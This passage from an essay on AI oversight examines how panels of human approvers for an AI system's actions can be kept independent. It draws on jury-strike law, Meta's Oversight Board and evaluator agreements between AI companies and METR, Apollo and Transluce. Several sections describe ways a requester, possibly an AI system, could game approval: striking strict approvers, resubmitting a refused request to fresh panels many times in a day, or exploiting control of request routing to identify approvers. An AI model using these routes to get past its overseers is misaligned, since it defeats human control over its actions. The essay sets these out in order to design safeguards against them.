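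*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Similarly, even if nobody could remove randomly chosen approvers, they could make poor decisions if their only description of an action came from the unit that wanted to take it.

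### Whether chosen evaluators can be independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that evaluators in this position can't be a real check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to recuse itself.

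Social ties expose a weakness in leaving recusals to the parties. A company has good reason to report an evaluator who holds a grudge against it, but little reason to report one who has friends there. The same would be true of a unit asking for approval. A neutral body would have to look for friendly conflicts itself, because the party that benefits from them won't report them.

Payment can create a similar dependence. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It plans to propose ways for governments to support such evaluators by December 15, 2026. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for their pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Goodfire's case is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks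 its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. But according to the same report, Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

METR's record with Anthropic is better than one would expect from Gyges's argument. In an October 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low. But METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not Anthropic's safeguards, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a high risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review under the older terms that applied to it, according to 春夏冬, but redacted none of it.

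The next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, was more restricted. Its terms let the company redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers cannot check it and have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence.

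METR could at least tell readers about the redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, as essential to the agreement. Transluce plans to report which requests for access OpenAI granted and which it declined. Such disclosure lets outsiders see the limits placed on evaluators and compare them across companies, though it does not stop a company from imposing them.

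### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, is closer to a panel of approvers because it makes binding decisions on individual cases. Under the Board's founding rules, a panel of five members, drawn largely at random, decides each case. At least one member must come from the region concerned. Meta cannot strike panelists, and the Board does not publish their names with the decision.

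The rules also protect members after they have voted. A separate trust pays them, and its trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for the content of a decision. A majority of the Board can send a draft decision to a newly drawn panel, but the company whose action is under review cannot.

Meta still had a large influence on the pool of Oversight Board members. It chose the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose other members, and it funded the trust. Members serve three-year terms that the trustees can renew, so a member who wants another term might worry about how the trustees will view a decision. The Board's structure therefore protects individual panels from influence better than it protects the membership list. The Board also normally reviews decisions after Meta has made them, while an approver would have to vote before the AI acts.

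### Reasons, and who judges them

An organization could require a reason for every removal and have a neutral body judge it, but jury selection shows that this is not enough if the body has to prove the motive of whoever requested the removal. Under *Batson*, lawyers can usually find a neutral reason for a strike, and judges rarely call it a pretext. The same would happen with approvers, since someone who often refuses requests will also have missed a deadline or asked an awkward question at some point, and that could be given as the reason for removal.

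Washington's test for jury strikes suggests a better rule. The neutral body could refuse to remove an approver if an informed outsider could think that the approver's expected vote played a part in the removal. This rule would work even when an AI system reassigns requests, although the system's motives may be even harder to establish than a lawyer's. An auditor could, however, rerun the system with a different voting record for the same approver and see whether the assignment changed.

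This rule would sometimes keep someone the organization had good reason to remove. It therefore needs an exception for verified conflicts of interest and failed tests, which an outsider can confirm without considering how anyone votes. The body must also decide before the action is taken. Courts can retry a defendant years after an improper strike, but an organization may have no way to take back a payment or retract published software.

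The body's independence matters as much as the test it applies. If executives appoint its members, pay them and decide whether they stay, the executives have only moved the power to remove approvers to another office. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to the company's executives and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent. Direct access to that committee is a useful protection, but the committee is still part of the larger organization under evaluation.

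### Hidden names

If a requester cannot tell approvers apart, its strikes are random. Striking three of six unknown people leaves the chance of unanimous approval at 0.8%, the same as with no strikes. Hiding approvers' names and past votes is therefore one of the few protections that work even when nobody can detect a bad reason for a strike. It would also protect approvers from pressure and punishment when their terms come up for renewal.

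Secrecy makes conflicts of interest harder to find. To help find them, the requesting unit could list anyone with a connection to the action before the draw, when it does not yet know who will serve. A neutral registrar would check the list, remove people with real conflicts and draw from the rest. The unit could pad the list with strict approvers it recognized from earlier cases, so the registrar should demand evidence of each person's connection.

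Approvers' names are also hard to hide in a small organization. Colleagues may recognize one another's questions, and the system that delivers requests needs an address for each approver. If the same AI system both requests approval and routes the requests, the names can't be hidden from it. An organization that wants secret panels would need to separate those two jobs, ideally by having someone outside the organization do the routing.

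### One draw, with a record

A random draw protects the panel only if the requester has to accept it. With majority voting, a bad request has a 10% chance of approval from one panel of three. The chance rises to 20% if a refused request can go to a second, newly drawn panel, 36% with four panels and 67% with ten. Four draws therefore give the requester a slightly better chance than striking three of six candidates. Under a unanimity rule, it would take thirteen draws to match the strikes. A prosecutor could not realistically retry a case that many times, but an AI system might be able to revise and resubmit a request thirteen times in a day.

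The simplest rule is to send every revised request back to the people who refused the original. They can judge whether the revision deals with their objections, and the requester gains nothing from trivial changes. If one of them has left, the registrar can draw one replacement.

This rule could leave a good request with three unreasonable approvers. An appeal to a larger random panel would solve that problem while adding little risk that bad requests are approved. A majority of nine new approvers would approve a bad request only 2% of the time, so allowing one such appeal raises its total chance of approval from 10% to about 12%. A second panel of three would raise it much more.

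None of this works if someone can secretly discard an unfavorable draw. The organization should fix the list of eligible people before each draw, take its random numbers from a source it does not control, and record the result before anyone sees it. The log should show every removal, who asked for it, the reason and the replacement. Outsiders could use FINRA's log to check removals in the Wells Fargo dispute, but the English government kept no count of the jurors whom prosecutors set aside through vetting.

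### Audits over many cases

A log also makes it possible to see patterns that don't show in any single case. Suppose half of the eligible approvers have refused one of a unit's earlier requests, and two of the three people removed from its latest panel are among them. Even if the removals had nothing to do with past votes, at least two of the three would be earlier refusers half the time. Over twenty requests, the same proportion would be 40 earlier refusers among 60 removals, and chance would produce at least that many less than 1% of the time.

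Audits are likely to work better for approvers of AI actions than they have for juries, because an organization could give one auditor all its records. The auditor should also compare the eligible list with the larger group it came from, because an eligibility rule or competence test can exclude strict people even if no individual removal looks suspicious.

Twenty requests might pass before a pattern of removals becomes clear, and any of them could be for the harmful action. A pattern also doesn't prove that a particular removal was wrong, as the research on prosecutors' strikes shows. An auditor who finds a pattern should therefore be able to suspend a party's power to remove approvers without proving that the party misused it in a specific case.

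### An appointed opponent

When nobody opposes a request, an organization can appoint someone to do so. The Catholic Church long used a devil's advocate to argue against declaring someone a saint. For AI actions, the appointed opponent could question the requester's account, find omitted evidence and challenge the removal of approvers from the panel. This would help even if nobody could strike approvers, because approvers who hear only one side may not know what to ask.

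Giving the opponent strikes is more questionable, because they would protect the organization least when its approvers were already too lenient. If nine people are drawn and each side strikes three, a bad request has a 0.3% chance of unanimous approval, compared with 0.8% under a random draw. The chance is lower only because lenient people are a minority in the pool, and equal strikes favor whichever group is larger. If 60% of approvers were lenient, equal strikes would raise the chance of unanimous approval from 22% to 48%.

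If both sides could strike approvers, they would also remove people at either extreme, including a lone approver who had noticed a danger the others missed. Letting the opponent argue but not strike avoids this, as long as the requester can't strike either.

The opponent needs the same protection as the approvers. If executives choose the opponent and can decline to renew the appointment, they may replace one who is persuasive. A regulator or the neutral registrar could instead appoint the opponent for a fixed term. The log should also record how often the opponent persuades a panel to refuse, since one who never succeeds may be facing only good requests or may not be trying.
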